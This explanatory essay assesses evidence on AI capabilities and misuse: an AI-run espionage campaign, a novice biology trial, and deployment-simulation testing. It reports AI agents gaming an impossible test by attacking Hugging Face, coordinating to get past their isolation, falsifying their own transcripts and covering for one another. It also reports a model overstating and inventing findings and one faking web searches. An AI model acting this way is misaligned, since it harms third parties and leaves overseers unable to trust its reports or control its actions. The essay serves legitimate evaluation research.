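Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

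Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Even if Claude took only one hour and the person took ten minutes, the person accounted for only about 14% of the total time. But time doesn't measure difficulty, and choosing a target well may matter more than hours of scanning. People had also built the software that directed Claude's work.

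The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, so the campaign is good evidence that Claude could use existing tools throughout a long operation, but weak evidence that it could invent new kinds of attack. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

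Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and objected that they couldn't verify the account. The report contains no internet addresses, file signatures or other technical traces that defenders could look for in their systems. Anthropic bases the 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation or publish its evidence that a state was involved. It also sees only how people use Claude, so if the attackers did some of the work by hand or with other software, the true human share was larger.

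Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since it argues in the same report that these abilities make Claude crucial for defence. But most of the doubts are about how autonomously Claude acted. If the intrusions otherwise happened as described, Claude could do a large part of a real attack, even if it did only half the work in these.

Anthropic probably learned more from the campaign about how attackers use AI than about what Claude can do. It had already seen cyber capabilities double in six months in its own evaluations, but it was struck by how quickly attackers were using them at scale.

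Misuse reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because they include only cases a company detected and chose to publish. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists one tracked group for the GTG-1002 report and 37 for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The GTG-1002 report covered a single campaign, and better detection would also raise the count, though misuse may well have grown too. If a company catches 10% of 200 misusers one year and 40% of 100 the next, its reported cases double even though the number of misusers has halved.

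### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about groups of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results of an inquiry by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

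Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They divided the effort into large projects, passed assignments to one another and developed rules to avoid duplicating work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others.

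METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This elicitation gap differs from those caused by weak prompts or missing memory, because a test of one agent can be accurate for that agent and still greatly understate what a thousand copies can do together.

Earlier tests had pointed to some of this behaviour. METR's June evaluation had found frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and OpenAI knew that the model had tried to get another instance to help hide misbehaviour. But these findings didn't show that hundreds of agents could organise themselves. METR's time-horizon tasks mostly don't involve other agents, and the test that led to the attack revealed this ability by accident, as it wasn't designed to measure cooperation.

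The inquiry's findings are also a reason to be cautious about inferring abilities from transcripts. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, but more extensive changes might have been harder to notice.

The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the material. Their data didn't include all the communication between the agents under investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The exact counts may therefore be slightly wrong, but such errors could hardly make it look as if hundreds of agents were doing organised work.

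OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, using the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and tempting but forbidden targets. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The test measures whether a model will break the rules, not how well it can coordinate. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

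### No disaster yet

The absence of incidents is stronger evidence that AI systems lack a dangerous ability when people have made more attempts to use them for it. This also applies when people argue that AI systems can't help anyone cause a catastrophe because nobody has yet used one to do so.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

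(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A success rate above about 3% is hard to reconcile with 100 failed attempts in a row.

Even then, finding no successes is less reassuring than it seems, because if the true success rate were at the upper bound, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

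For a catastrophe, n is the number of competent, motivated attempts, and nobody knows that number. A model may have 100 million users but no user who both wants to release a virus and can act on the model's advice. Some successes may also stay secret, or become public without anyone learning that AI was involved. The table shows how the bound changes if only one success in ten becomes known.

| Competent, motivated attempts | Upper bound if every success becomes known | Upper bound if one in ten does |
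|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The top row could be the right one for biological attacks. If so, the absence of a disaster is no evidence about the success rate.

Attempts are often not independent either. If 50 people follow the same mistaken plan, their failures provide little more evidence than a single failure would. Attempts with last year's models also provide little evidence about this year's, so the count of attempts starts again, at least partly, with each major release.

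To cause a disaster, attackers need not only a capable model but also materials, equipment, practical skill and enough secrecy to finish. If the steps the model can't help with succeed only 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts all fail, even if the model helps perfectly with the rest. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of the whole plot, which can be low because of the steps that don't involve AI.

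The argument from silence is stronger for crimes such as fraud and data theft, because many people attempt them for money and victims often notice. If a model had been widely available for a year and no investigator had found criminals using it successfully, that would be decent evidence that it offered them little help. This assumes that investigators were looking for AI use and that criminals weren't using another model instead.

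### Paying novices to try

Researchers can pay people to try tasks that almost no one attempts alone for legitimate reasons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

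The researchers supplied nearly everything that ordinary use lacks. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and provided an equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. The results were checked independently, so a success would be noticed.

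Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks at the core of the process. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Their clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

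So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Assuming a 5% false-positive rate, the lack of a significant result should lower a 50% belief in a doubling only to about 40%, and a 50% belief in a tripling to 22%.

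The trial measured what novices could do with the models, which may be far less than what the models can do. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and some hardly used the models at all. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough. The models also made mistakes, especially in a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

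Real attackers could do better or worse than these volunteers. They would have to obtain equipment and materials, which the researchers provided, and combine all the steps, which the participants didn't have to do. But they might have more skill, time and determination. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is decent evidence against a very large benefit to novices at that time but little evidence about the models of late 2026.

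### Tests built from real conversations

Paying people to try is expensive and covers only a few tasks. It is cheaper to take users' past conversations and see what a new model would do in the same situations. This also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI researchers developed one version of this, which they call deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with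 the new model to test their predictions.

The method largely solved the problem of recognition for chats. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it recognized at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Telling a model that it is talking to real users works less well. In the experiments for *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were in a test.

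When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, covers only banned content such as sexual material. On the categories that both methods cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It also greatly underestimated how often a model would use a web search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product.

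Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. By using copies of the code and imitating past results, Williams and colleagues simulated sessions that another model could barely tell from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that Claude Code sessions collected from AISI's own staff make it possible to separate signs of testing in the task from those in the software environment. If a task looks like a test even in real use, a model's suspicion of it does less to make the test unrepresentative.

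Realistic tests may become more important as models get better at recognising artificial ones. The AI publication Transformer reports that Astra's outputs expressed much more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its own results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

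Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately, with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The researchers' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.1 showed the calculator habit at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in real use.

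All these simulations measure how often a model misbehaves when users make ordinary requests, not what it could do if someone asked for dangerous help. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will think of only once a more capable model is available.

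A developer could adapt the method to recover some of the data missing because of refusals. It could take a random sample of the advanced cybersecurity requests that its public model refused, run each one on isolated machines using a version of the model that doesn't refuse them, and ask experts to judge the results. If 60 of 100 attempts worked, the success rate across all the refused requests would probably be between 50% and 70%, a much narrower range than 0.9% to 99.4%. This estimate would cover only attacks that people had already requested, so evaluators would still have to think of others themselves.
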